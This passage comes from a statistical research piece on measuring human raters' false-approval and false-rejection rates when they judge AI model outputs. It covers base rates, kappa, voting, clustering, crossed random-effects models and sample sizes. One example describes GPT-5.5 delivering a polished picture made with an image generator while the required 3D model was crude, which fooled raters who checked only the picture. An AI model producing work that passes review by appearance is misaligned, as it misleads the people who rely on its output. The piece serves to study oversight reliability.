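where p is the stated probability, q is the corrected one, and α and β are numbers that they fitted to the feedback items, whose true answers they knew. Correcting each person separately made the misses worse. Epping and colleagues suggest that there were too few feedback items per person for a stable correction, and that this method can overcorrect when targets are rare. Another likely reason is that a well-calibrated person seldom gives a probability above 50% when only 20% of cells are cancerous, so a cut-off at 50% misses many of them.

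The average of nine recalibrated answers was still too low. In one example, about 75% of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were cancerous. A second correction, fitted to the averages, moved many of these images above 50%, which is why misses fell so sharply with few extra false alarms. This worked with gold labels for a third of the images, which many labelling projects may not have.

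The raters' mistakes also carried over into training. An image classifier trained on their combined yes-or-no labels missed 24% of the cancerous cells, slightly fewer than the 28% that the labels themselves missed. A reward model trained on human verdicts could become biased towards approval in the same way, though Epping and colleagues tested only image classifiers.

### Why balanced tests and seeded errors can mislead

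A test set with equal numbers of right and wrong outputs conveniently gives researchers plenty of both. But if raters respond to rarity as people do in visual search, their FAR on such a set will underestimate their FAR where errors are rare. The accuracy-maximising rater in the earlier table approves 18% of wrong outputs on a balanced set and 62% when 10% of outputs are wrong.

Reweighting the results to the true base rate doesn't solve this, because the rater's error rates change with the base rate. If 10% of outputs are wrong and we assume an FAR and FRR of 18% each, we would predict approval about 15 points below correctness. With the rates this rater would actually have, approval would be about 5 points above correctness.

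The same problem affects comparisons between checkpoints. If a later checkpoint makes fewer mistakes and raters notice, their FAR can rise even though the model's mistakes are no harder to see. Reporting d′ helps distinguish the two explanations, because d′ falls when mistakes are harder to see but not when raters only shift their criterion. The distinction is less clear if raters also skim more when they expect few errors, since skimming lowers d′ too.

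Seeding known errors among the outputs to check on raters creates a different problem, because it makes errors more common. Suppose that 5% of a model's outputs are wrong, and that one in ten of the items raters see is a seeded error. The raters then see wrong outputs 14.5% of the time, almost three times as often as they would without the check. Feedback on the seeded items could make them even more alert. The study would then measure the FAR of raters who expect errors, which may be lower than their FAR on ordinary work.

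Evans and colleagues avoided most of this problem by inserting their cases slowly. Epping and colleagues recommend keeping two sets of items. The measurement set has the same share of targets as production, and the feedback set has whatever share improves the raters' work. Even then, the feedback set can affect the measurement, because the study of security officers suggests that a change in criterion can outlast the items that caused it. The measured rates therefore apply to raters who receive the same feedback, and may be too favourable for those who don't.

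### From images to text and code

Nearly all of these experiments used images, and none had raters judge the outputs of a language model. There are still two reasons to expect some effect when raters read text or code. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference in the effect between medical images, simulated luggage, everyday objects and letters. A rater who expects few errors also has the same incentive to demand more evidence of an error in text or code as in an image.

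The size of the prevalence effect could be quite different for raters of model outputs, however. People in visual search usually look for a known kind of target in a single picture, while a rater may spend minutes on an argument that could be wrong in many ways. A rater who can run the code may get evidence so clear that the criterion hardly matters. The one task that used written material, in which people picked out unethical research proposals, produced the opposite of the usual prevalence effect. Correcting a measured FAR by a factor taken from studies of luggage or mammogram screening would be a mistake without a test on model outputs.

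Most visual-search studies also used very rare targets. In the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues reviewed, targets usually appeared in 2% to 5% of trials, and few conditions exceeded 10%. There is therefore little evidence on whether raters miss more errors when a model gets, say, a fifth of its answers wrong.

### Matching the base rate or varying it

The simplest remedy is to match the test to the work being studied, with the same share of wrong outputs and the same information given to raters about that share. This can be expensive, because if 5% of outputs are wrong, raters must judge 2,000 outputs to see 100 wrong ones.

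Alternatively, researchers can vary the base rate and report how the errors change. They could randomly assign raters to sets with 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% wrong outputs, drawing the wrong outputs for every set from one pool and the correct outputs from another. Pesenti and colleagues used this design with galaxy images, so the mix changed between groups but the kind of image did not. If researchers reported the FAR, FRR, d′ and criterion at each base rate, readers could look up the rates for their own setting and compare two studies at a base rate both covered.

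Comparing checkpoints may require two measurements. To test whether a later checkpoint's errors are harder to spot, researchers should show raters the same share of wrong outputs from each checkpoint, preferably mixed together so that raters can't form separate expectations. To measure how many errors raters miss in practice, researchers should keep each checkpoint's natural share of wrong outputs. The two FARs can differ even with the same raters and the same pool of outputs.

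Getting people to find more rare targets has proved difficult in visual search. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and others tried, including having people search in pairs and making them answer more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and these also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over double screening. A study that adds such bursts or test cases should report the FRR along with the FAR, because raters who simply reject more often will also catch more errors.

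## What does disagreement between raters do to the estimate?

When two raters give different verdicts on the same output, exactly one of them contradicts the gold label. So if two raters disagree on 30% of outputs, their average overall error rate must be at least 15%. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because both raters can be wrong about the same output. How much we can trust the measured FAR, FRR and gap depends on whether raters make errors at random or make the same mistakes.

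### Random slips

Some verdicts carry no information about the output, for example because the rater pressed the wrong button or gave up and guessed. Suppose a fraction e of all verdicts are coin flips and the rest follow the raters' usual error rates. Coin flips approve half of the outputs whether they are right or wrong, so their own gap is ½ − c, and

measured gap = (1 − e) × gap + e × (½ − c)

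Take careful raters with a FAR of 10% and an FRR of 5%, and let 20% of their verdicts be coin flips:

| Share correct (c) | Approved, no coin flips | Gap, no coin flips | Gap, 20% coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | +7 points | +11.6 points |
| 50% | 52.5% | +2.5 points | +2.0 points |
| 90% | 86.5% | −3.5 points | −10.8 points |

Coin flips pull the share approved towards 50%. This raises approval when a model is mostly wrong, making raters look more lenient than they are, and lowers it when the model is mostly right, which can hide real leniency. The rater from the first section, with a FAR of 30% and an FRR of 10%, has a gap of +2 points at c = 70%. If 20% of the ratings are coin flips, the gap becomes −2.4 points.

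This affects comparisons between checkpoints even if the share of coin flips stays the same. The careful raters' effective FAR rises from 10% to 18% and their FRR from 5% to 14%, so each 10-point rise in correctness lowers the gap by 3.2 points instead of 1.5. Their d′ falls from 2.9 to 2.0, while their criterion hardly moves. A researcher who saw d′ fall between checkpoints might conclude that the model's errors had become subtler, when the raters had only become more careless.

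Unsure raters may not guess evenly between approving and rejecting. If they approve 80% of the time, 80% replaces the ½ in the formula. At c = 50%, the careful raters' gap would be +8 points instead of +2.

### Shared errors and voting

Taking the majority label works well against random mistakes. If each rater independently has a 30% chance of approving a wrong output, the chance that at least two of three approve it is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 21.6%. With five raters, the chance of a wrong majority falls to 16.3%.

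Voting works less well when some outputs are more deceptive than others, and it can backfire. In every row of this table, the average rater approves 30% of the wrong outputs:

| Wrong outputs | FAR, one rater | FAR, three votes | FAR, five votes | FAR, very many votes | Agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each fools 30% of raters | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 0% | 58% |
| Half fool 10%, half fool 50% | 30% | 26.4% | 25.4% | 25% | 66% |
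| Half fool nobody, half fool 60% | 30% | 32.4% | 34.1% | 50% | 76% |

In the last row, the deceptive outputs fool most raters, so each additional pair of votes makes the majority more likely to approve them. The raters also agree with one another most in that row. (The same mechanism made voting worse for the rare cancerous cells in the previous section.)

Taking a majority vote changes the quantity being estimated from a single rater's error rate to the panel's. Calculating either rate from the other requires knowing how the raters' mistakes are spread over the outputs. For example, a three-person panel with a FAR of 21.6% could consist of people who each miss 30% of errors independently, or of people who all miss the same 21.6%.

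The rate a study should report depends on its purpose. The individual rate is the right one for estimating how often a single reviewer will miss a bug. For estimating the effect on a reward model, the average matters less than the number of outputs that most raters misjudge, because shared mistakes harm the model more than random ones.

Shared errors often come from a shared way of checking. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an architecture project for which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model and photorealistic pictures of a bathroom. The picture looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and untextured. Adding more raters who looked only at the picture would not help, because they would probably all be fooled, but telling one rater to open the 3D file would help.

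### Agreement, chance and kappa

Without a gold label, researchers often report how well raters agree, usually with a correction for chance. Two raters who each approve 90% of outputs at random will agree on 82% of them, since both approve 81% and both reject 1%. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds this level:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (100% − chance agreement)

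Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If each rater approves a share a of the outputs, the agreement expected by chance is a² + (1 − a)².

Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for shared mistakes. For example, two raters who each have a FAR of 30% and an FRR of 10% are each 80% accurate on a set in which half of the outputs are wrong. If they err independently, they agree on 70% of outputs and have a kappa of 0.38, but if they make exactly the same mistakes, their kappa is 1.

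Kappa also depends on the base rate. The table follows the two independent raters as the model improves:

| Share correct (c) | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Accuracy of each rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 52% | 0.38 | 80% |
| 80% | 77% | 66% | 0.34 | 86% |
| 95% | 81% | 77% | 0.15 | 89% |
| 98% | 82% | 80% | 0.07 | 90% |

Agreement and accuracy rise while kappa collapses, although the raters' FAR and FRR never change. In 1990 Feinstein and Cicchetti described this combination of high agreement and low kappa as a paradox. It arises because two raters agree beyond chance only when they respond to the same real differences between outputs, and a set in which nearly everything is correct contains few such differences. For raters who err independently at the same rates,

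kappa = c × (1 − c) × (1 − FAR − FRR)² / (a × (1 − a))

so kappa goes to zero as c approaches either 0% or 100%. The raters in the table would have a kappa of only 0.08 if 5% of outputs were correct. Kappas from two checkpoints with different base rates are thus no more comparable than two gaps are.

A low kappa can also reflect which cases the researchers count. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked professional sleep scorers to mark arousals, brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings. Kappa between pairs of scorers averaged only 0.10 to 0.12. The researchers calculated it over events that at least two people had marked. This excluded the long stretches that nobody marked, where everyone agreed, and the marks that only one person made, where the scorers disagreed.

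Disagreement on this scale makes it hard to choose a gold label. Kraft and colleagues used two. One came from routine clinical work, where a single expert had scored each recording, so a participant's "error" might only be a difference in habit from that expert. The other was a consensus built mostly from the participants' own unaided marks. This evens out individual habits, but if most scorers share a mistake, it becomes part of the gold label and a scorer who avoided it is marked wrong. Participants are also partly scored against themselves, which makes them look more accurate.

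### The 94.4% agreement of the Remote Labor Index

Agreement figures are hardest to interpret when nearly all verdicts are the same, and *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) is an extreme case. Six AI agents attempted freelance projects that professionals had already completed, such as product designs, animations and data analyses. Each piece of work went to three human evaluators, who compared it with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. The majority verdict counted. The agents passed on only 0.8% to 2.5% of projects, or 1.75% on average. Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% agreement between evaluators on this pass-or-fail measure and take it as a sign of high reliability.

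Two evaluators who each passed 1.75% of the work at random would agree 96.6% of the time (0.0175² + 0.9825²), which is more than 94.4%. If both failed all the work without looking at it, they would agree every time.

It would be wrong to conclude that the evaluators did worse than chance, because the two figures don't describe the same verdicts. If 94.4% is the agreement between pairs of evaluators, they disagreed on 5.6% of the work. Every disagreement contains one pass, so individual evaluators must have passed at least 2.8% on average. The published pass rates are lower because they come after the majority vote, and because Mazeika and colleagues then audited every pass to remove false approvals. Kappa depends heavily on how often individual evaluators passed work before those two steps:

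| Work that individual evaluators passed | Chance agreement | Kappa if observed agreement is 94.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 94.6% | −0.03 |
| 4% | 92.3% | 0.27 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 82.0% | 0.69 |

The same 94.4% is compatible with both no agreement beyond chance and fairly good agreement, and we can't determine which is right from the published pass rates.

"Agreement" among three evaluators is also ambiguous. If it means the share of work on which all three agreed, they split on 5.6% of it. If it means the average over pairs, they split on 8.4%, because two of the three pairs disagree in every split. If it means how often an individual evaluator matched the majority, they split on 16.8%. All three figures are more than twice the best agent's pass rate, so the evaluators may have disagreed about far more work than they accepted.

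The agreement rate also depends on which work is sampled. Mazeika and colleagues revised their instructions until evaluators agreed on at least 85% of a random subset of projects, and agreement reached 94.4% with the final version. When most work fails, 85% is a weak requirement, since two people who each pass 8% of the work at random would meet it. Much of the work was also easy to reject. Evaluators found that 36% was incomplete and 18% had corrupted or otherwise unusable files. Agreement on such cases is little evidence of how reliably they judge work that is nearly good enough.

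Audits give more direct evidence of accuracy than agreement does. Besides checking every pass, two members of the team re-examined work from 50 random projects and found no case where evaluators had wrongly preferred the professional's version. They conclude with 95% confidence that the false negative rate is at most 5.8%. But that rate is a share of nearly all the work, whereas an FRR is a share of only the acceptable work. If 5.8% of the rejected work had been acceptable, evaluators would have wrongly rejected more than three times as much work as they accepted, for an FRR of about 77%. The true FRR may well be close to zero, but the sample contains too little acceptable work to show this.

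Newer agents have raised the base rate. According to the Center for AI Safety, by July 2026 the pass rate was 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The leaderboard in Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* shows 94.4% agreement alongside the new pass rates, but that figure comes from the original paper, whose agents passed far less often. At a pass rate of 15.8%, chance agreement is only 73.4%, so if agreement were still 94.4%, kappa would be about 0.79, which would be good evidence of consistent judgement. However, Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex.

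The paper's second agreement figure is much lower than the one for pass-or-fail verdicts, but it is easier to defend. When evaluators compared the work of two agents and could prefer either one or neither, they agreed 56.9% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues put chance agreement at 33%, which assumes that evaluators use the three answers equally often. On that assumption, kappa is about 0.36. The gap between the raw percentages is little reason to trust the pass-or-fail verdicts far more than the preferences.

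### Judgements without a right answer

Whether a client would accept a drawing is already partly a matter of taste. During model training, raters also judge whether an output is harmful, rude or politically fair, and they may disagree on these questions without anyone being wrong.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many such ratings don't express a stable preference. They looked for cases where the same person had rated the same thing more than once in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers. One person had scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In a second collection, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, and three pairs of requests asked for the same thing in different words. A person's two scores for a pair differed by more than 15 points in 29% of comparisons and by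 more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

In PluriHarms, this inconsistency did not average out over many raters, as pure noise mostly would. The less consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of the requests. They also found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers could not easily screen them out in advance.

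This is the uneven guessing described above, with careless or undecided raters leaning towards leniency. Another possible explanation is that harsh raters look consistent only because they use less of the scale. A person who scores nearly every request between 90 and 100 will rarely give two scores that differ by more than 10 points. If so, removing inconsistent raters would select for harsh raters as well as careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering or reweighting raters in this way produces better reward models.

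The 18.6% is therefore not an error rate. To call the original verdicts wrong, we would need a gold label for harmfulness that doesn't depend on which raters we ask, and here we have only the majority labels from before and after filtering. A person who finds a request harmless when most others find it harmful may not have misread anything. A FAR calculated against the majority label would measure how unusual that person's views are.

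Inconsistency can still count as a fault, since a person who scores the same greeting 10 and then 100 can't have meant both. But a rater can also apply an odd idea of "harmful" with perfect consistency, so consistency doesn't show that the ratings are sound. Developers can give some value judgements a right answer by writing a rule and asking whether the output breaks it. Error can then be measured against an agreed reading of the rule, though people may still dispute the rule itself.

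### Individual verdicts and repeated judgements

Researchers can separate shared errors from random slips if they publish every individual verdict, with a code for the rater and another for the output, instead of the majority label alone. Suppose three raters judge each of 100 wrong outputs and approve 30% of them on average. The two extreme cases from the voting table would then produce, on average:

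| Raters who approve the output | Each output fools 30% | Half fool nobody, half fool 60% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 outputs | 53 outputs |
| One | 44 outputs | 14 outputs |
| Two | 19 outputs | 22 outputs |
| All three | 3 outputs | 11 outputs |

Both columns contain 90 approvals, so they have the same average FAR, but the approvals follow different patterns. With the individual verdicts, a reader can see this difference and calculate the error rate for one person or a panel of three, as well as kappa and the approval rates it depends on. Outputs that all raters approve against the gold label are worth rechecking, because the label may be wrong. As with any recheck, researchers should include some outputs on which the raters and the label agreed.

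Individual verdicts don't reveal how many of them were guesses, since two raters may also disagree because each has a settled but different view. For that, some raters must judge the same output twice. If a fraction e of verdicts are fair coin flips and the rest never change, the share of repeated verdicts that differ is r = ½ × [1 − (1 − e)²], which gives

e = 1 − √(1 − 2r)

If raters contradict themselves on 18% of repeats, e is 20%. Solving the noise formula in reverse then corrects the measured gap. In the formula's first example, where c = 20%, the correction reduces the gap from 11.6 points to 7. A researcher who wants to know how raters perform in practice should also report the uncorrected figure, because raters' slips are part of that performance.

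The estimate of e is too low if raters remember their first verdict, and too high if they notice something new on the second reading. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and preferably in a different session. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They also advise at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which at those percentages means roughly 190 to 400 judgements each. That is feasible for someone who scores short replies all day, but a rater who spends ten minutes on each program would need more than 30 hours. A study of such programs would have to repeat a larger share of the items or estimate a single e for all raters.

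## How uncertain is an error rate from a few raters and a few hundred outputs?

Careless verdicts and shared mistakes can bias a measured error rate in a study of any size. In a small study, the rate also depends on which raters and outputs it happened to include. Researchers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, but the usual formula treats every verdict as independent. Verdicts from the same rater tend to be alike, and so do verdicts on the same output, so the interval is too narrow.

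### The information in 1,000 verdicts

Suppose 10 raters each judge 100 wrong outputs, all different, and approve 300 of the 1,000. The usual standard error of the FAR is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000), or 1.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 33%. But some raters are more lenient than others, and ten is a small sample of the people who could have done the job. If three of the ten are unusually lenient, their leniency affects 300 verdicts.

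The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike the verdicts of one rater are:

ICC = variance between raters / (variance between raters + variance within raters)

The ICC is 0 if all raters have the same FAR, and 1 if each rater either approves every wrong output or rejects every one. At an average FAR of 30%, even an ICC of 0.1 means that the raters' individual FARs have a standard deviation of about 14 points, so it would not be unusual for one rater to approve 16% of wrong outputs and another 44%.

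The design effect is the factor by which this likeness multiplies the variance of the estimate. If each rater gives m verdicts,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

For the ten raters this is 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9, so their 1,000 verdicts carry about as much information as 92 independent ones. The table shows other ways to divide the work, with the same ICC:

| Raters | Verdicts each | Design effect | Equivalent independent verdicts | 95% interval around a FAR of 30% |
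|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 20.9 | 48 | ±13 points |
| 10 | 100 | 10.9 | 92 | ±9 points |
| 50 | 20 | 2.9 | 345 | ±5 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | ±3 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100.9 | 99 | ±9 points |

In the last row, the ten raters give ten times as many verdicts, but the interval hardly changes. However many outputs they judge, their verdicts can't provide more information than 10 / 0.1, or 100, independent ones.

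The ICC of raters who check model outputs is rarely known in advance. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most ICCs in practice lie between 0 and 0.20, but its clusters are groups such as seminar classes. A researcher planning a rater study would do better to estimate the ICC from a pilot.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the formula on real model evaluations, with groups of related problems in place of raters. When 100 maths problems came from 10 templates instead of 100, the standard deviation of a model's score rose from 2.7 to 9.2 points. On held-out problems, the increase was 3.5-fold, while the formula, using an ICC of 0.74 from pilot data, predicted 2.8-fold. The prediction was too low because the formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, but the 100-template draws used up much of the actual supply and so varied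 less than the formula predicts. This matters less for ten raters representing a large population.

### New raters and new outputs

In most studies the raters also share outputs, so there are two samples to generalise from, the raters and the outputs. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised experiments on language that took only one of their two samples into account. For example, researchers would compare how fast people read nouns and verbs, average each person's times over a short list of words, and test whether the difference was consistent across people. A positive result showed that other people would probably read those nouns faster than those verbs, but not that the same would hold for other nouns and verbs. Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, because it treats the words in the experiment as if they were the only ones of interest.

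Studies of raters can go wrong in the same way. Suppose ten raters judge 20 wrong programs from each of two checkpoints, and the second 20 happen to include five with very well hidden bugs. All ten raters will probably have a higher FAR at the second checkpoint, and a test across raters will find a consistent rise. Hiring 100 more raters would make the result more significant, although another 20 programs from the same checkpoint might show no rise. A test across programs has the opposite weakness. If the ten raters happen to be easily impressed by the second checkpoint's style, the rise may appear consistently across programs but not with other raters.

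When every rater judges the same wrong outputs, the variance of the measured FAR is approximately

variance = V(raters) / R + V(outputs) / J + V(rest) / (R × J)

where R is the number of raters, J the number of outputs, and each V the variance from that source. A test across raters leaves out the second term, and a test across outputs leaves out the first. Take 10 raters, 100 wrong outputs and a FAR of 30%, with 10% of the variance between raters and 20% between outputs. The standard error is then 5.2 points. Doubling the outputs reduces it to 4.9 points, and doubling the raters reduces it to 3.9.

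Testing only across people or only across items can produce far too many false positives. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with no real difference to find. In extreme cases, either test alone gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended, which is at least half the time for a test at the usual 5% level.

Clark's remedy combined the two tests. If F1 is the test statistic across people and F2 the one across items, the combined statistic is

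minF′ = F1 × F2 / (F1 + F2)

With about 30 raters and 30 outputs, a statistic above roughly 4 is significant. An F1 of 6 and an F2 of 5 would each pass, but their minF′ is only 2.7, so requiring both tests to be significant is not enough. Schuurman (2011) summarises a later reply to Clark that accepts the test across people when researchers have carefully matched the items between conditions. Matching is harder for checkpoints, because two checkpoints can attempt the same problems but will usually make different mistakes.

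Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, show how much the choice of test can matter. Three people rated how well emojis from eight models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. Of the 28 differences between pairs of models, 19 were significant in a test across sentences, but none were in a test across raters. A test across three people has little power, so the
second result doesn't show that the models were equally good. Removing one rater changed the top-ranked model in two of three cases. Rating emojis is more a matter of taste than checking a program, but Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that no number of sentences would make a ranking by three raters reliable by the usual standard, whereas 27 raters would be enough with the existing 290 sentences.

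### A model with raters and outputs

A logistic model with crossed random effects handles both samples together. "Crossed" means that any rater may judge any output. To compare the FAR at checkpoints A and B, a researcher can fit it to the verdicts on wrong outputs:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β × B + u + w × B + v

Here p is the probability that a particular rater approves a particular wrong output, and B is 1 for outputs from checkpoint B and 0 for those from checkpoint A.

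| Term | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| α | Log-odds that a typical rater approves a typical wrong output from A | −1.1 |
| β | Change in the log-odds at B for a typical rater | +0.3 |
| u | How much more lenient this rater is than a typical one | Standard deviation 0.7 |
| w | How much more this rater's leniency changes at B than a typical rater's | Standard deviation 0.2 |
| v | How much more deceptive this output is than a typical one | Standard deviation 1.0 |

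The model treats u, w and v as random draws from normal distributions centred on zero and estimates the spread of each. With these values, a typical rater approves a typical wrong output from checkpoint A 25% of the time. A rater one standard deviation more lenient approves the same output 40% of the time, and approves an output one standard deviation more deceptive 65% of the time.

The average error rate over all raters and outputs is about 30%, compared with 25% for a typical rater and output, because probability isn't a linear function of log-odds. At checkpoint B the average is about 35%. A study that reports the rate for a typical rater and output can't be compared directly with one that reports the average.

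The term w matters when comparing checkpoints. If the same people judge both checkpoints, their general leniency u affects both FARs and largely cancels out, but some people still respond more than others to the change of checkpoint. Leaving out w, which captures this variation, would make β look more certain than it is. Fitting the same model to correct outputs gives the FRR.

*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) uses a related model for ratings of conversations, with random effects for conversation and annotator. The model is linear because the ratings are scores rather than yes-or-no verdicts.

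A bootstrap that resamples both raters and outputs requires fewer assumptions. The researcher draws as many raters as there were in the study, with replacement, so that some may appear more than once and others not at all, and draws outputs the same way within each checkpoint. As *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains for participants and test items, the data from a participant drawn twice on an item drawn three times count six times. The researcher recalculates the change in FAR, repeats the procedure thousands of times, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. If the same people judged both checkpoints, each draw of raters must apply to both.

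McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap is exact for crossed data. According to *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011), resampling both raters and outputs usually overstates the variance slightly, which is safer than understating it.

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when researchers ignore that each rater judges many items. Using 123 people's safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations, they simulated a comparison between a model that matched the ratings and a deliberately worse one. The p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they resampled raters separately for each conversation, and 0.045 when they kept each rater's verdicts together.

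Neither method works well with very few raters. Ten raters give only a rough estimate of how much raters vary, and three give almost no information about it. In Qiu's tests, 95% intervals from resampling whole groups contained the true score 85% of the time when the groups were ten templates. For software tasks grouped by source, the figure was 82% with four sources and 53% with two. A ten-rater study also has few groups, so its intervals could be too narrow as well.

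### The cost of rare errors

Only wrong outputs provide information about the FAR, so a study of a good model can collect many verdicts and still estimate the FAR imprecisely. If 10% of 300 outputs are wrong and raters approve 9 of those 30, the estimated FAR is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 17% to 48% even if the verdicts are independent.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual formula is unreliable for samples this small. In its simulations with 100 data points, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When the observed error rate is zero, as when raters catch all of 20 wrong outputs, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which implies that they could never miss one. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends for independent data, runs from 0% to 16% in this case.

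Comparing two checkpoints takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ at the 5% significance level, with independent verdicts and different outputs, each checkpoint needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

wrong outputs. This is an unpaired version of the sample-size formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives for comparing models.

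| Change in FAR | Wrong outputs per checkpoint | All outputs, if half are wrong | All outputs, if 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 50% | 90 | 180 | 900 |
| 30% to 40% | 350 | 710 | 3,500 |
| 30% to 35% | 1,370 | 2,750 | 13,700 |

Rating 13,700 outputs at ten minutes each would take nearly 2,300 hours per checkpoint. Using the gold labels to give raters a set in which most outputs are wrong would save time, but the prevalence effect could then change the FAR.

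Measuring the gap instead uses all the outputs but doesn't help. If 10% of outputs are wrong, a rise in the FAR from 30% to 35% raises the gap by only half a percentage point. With an FRR of 10%, detecting that increase would take about 75,000 outputs per checkpoint.

Clustering increases these numbers. If different people judge each checkpoint and the ICC is 0.1, a study would need about 137 raters per checkpoint to detect the rise from 30% to 35% with 80% power, even with unlimited outputs. If the same raters judge both checkpoints, it may need far fewer because their general leniency cancels out. If their individual changes in FAR have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, about ten raters would be enough, again with unlimited outputs.

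Pairing the outputs helps less. Miller recommends testing two models on the same questions and analysing the differences, since the same questions tend to be hard for both. For the FAR, though, a pair exists only where both checkpoints got the problem wrong, so a paired analysis would leave out the errors that training fixed and any new ones it introduced.

### Picking the checkpoint with the largest gap

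Researchers who measure several checkpoints and highlight the one with the largest gap tend to overstate that gap, because the largest measured gap is usually due partly to a large true gap and partly to luck.

Suppose that half of the outputs are wrong at every checkpoint and the raters always have a FAR of 30% and an FRR of 10%. The true gap is then +10 points throughout. With 200 independent verdicts per checkpoint, each measured gap has a standard error of about 3 points. On average, the largest measured gap is:

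| Checkpoints measured | Average of the largest gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | +10 points |
| 5 | +13.6 points |
| 10 | +14.7 points |
| 20 | +15.8 points |

Comparing the largest measured gap with the smallest produces an even larger bias. With ten checkpoints whose true gaps are equal, the two differ by more than 9 points on average. The bias shrinks if one checkpoint's true gap is much larger than the others, because chance then has little effect on which checkpoint has the largest measured gap. It grows if each checkpoint has its own small group of raters, because a lenient group can give its checkpoint the largest measured gap.

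Highlighting only significant results has a similar effect. With 100 wrong outputs per checkpoint, a measured rise in the FAR must be at least about 13 points to be significant. If the true rise is 5 points from 30%, the study has about a 12% chance of finding a significant result, and any significant rise it measures will be at least two and a half times the true rise.

Researchers can avoid the bias by choosing the checkpoint before they see the verdicts, for example by always using the last one. If they want to study the worst checkpoint, they can pick it with one set of verdicts and measure its gap again with new outputs and new raters. Publishing the results for all checkpoints lets readers see how much the highlighted one differs from the rest.

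### Raters in current guidance on error bars

Recent guidance on model evaluation covers many of these statistical methods, but mostly applies them to questions and answers rather than raters. Miller recommends clustered standard errors when questions come in groups, such as several about one passage. On one reading test, clustered standard errors were three times as large as those that ignored the grouping. *evalci* (2026), a software library that implements such methods, handles repeated answers to the same question and comparisons across models and benchmarks. HiBayES, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, models variation across repetitions, questions and subject areas.

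*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general. Two models can differ significantly on the first but not the second. This is Clark's point applied to benchmarks, but NIST draws the distinction only for questions. A study of raters must also state whether its FAR applies only to the raters who took part or to similar raters in general.

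Studies in this literature often use human ratings as the standard for judging something else. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates how many human reviews a study needs when an AI judge supplies additional ratings. It treats human ratings as the gold standard and considers a single rater, though it acknowledges that the reliability of human ratings is uncertain. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) checks an AI judge against two people on 480 items. Its sample-size calculation accounts for similarity among items that share a medical question (ICC 0.05, design effect 3.35) but not for differences between raters. *Skewed Score* (2025) comes closer to what a rater study needs because its models include individual differences among both graders and items, but it demonstrates them on simulated data.

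Some existing methods are easy to adapt. Miller's clustered formula, for example, can treat raters as the clusters. However, it leaves out the variation between outputs and, like the bootstrap, understates the uncertainty when there are few raters. Any such analysis requires a code identifying each rater, and Pandita and colleagues note that public benchmarks often omit these codes.

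## How much of the measured error comes from the time limit?

Researchers usually limit the time per output because raters are expensive. Wen and colleagues, for example, allowed 3 or 10 minutes depending on the task. A rater who runs out of time may approve a wrong output that they would have rejected with a few more minutes. The measured FAR therefore depends on the limit, and it can rise between checkpoints just because the outputs have become longer. Hiring more raters narrows the interval around an error rate, but it doesn't remove the error caused by giving them all too little time.

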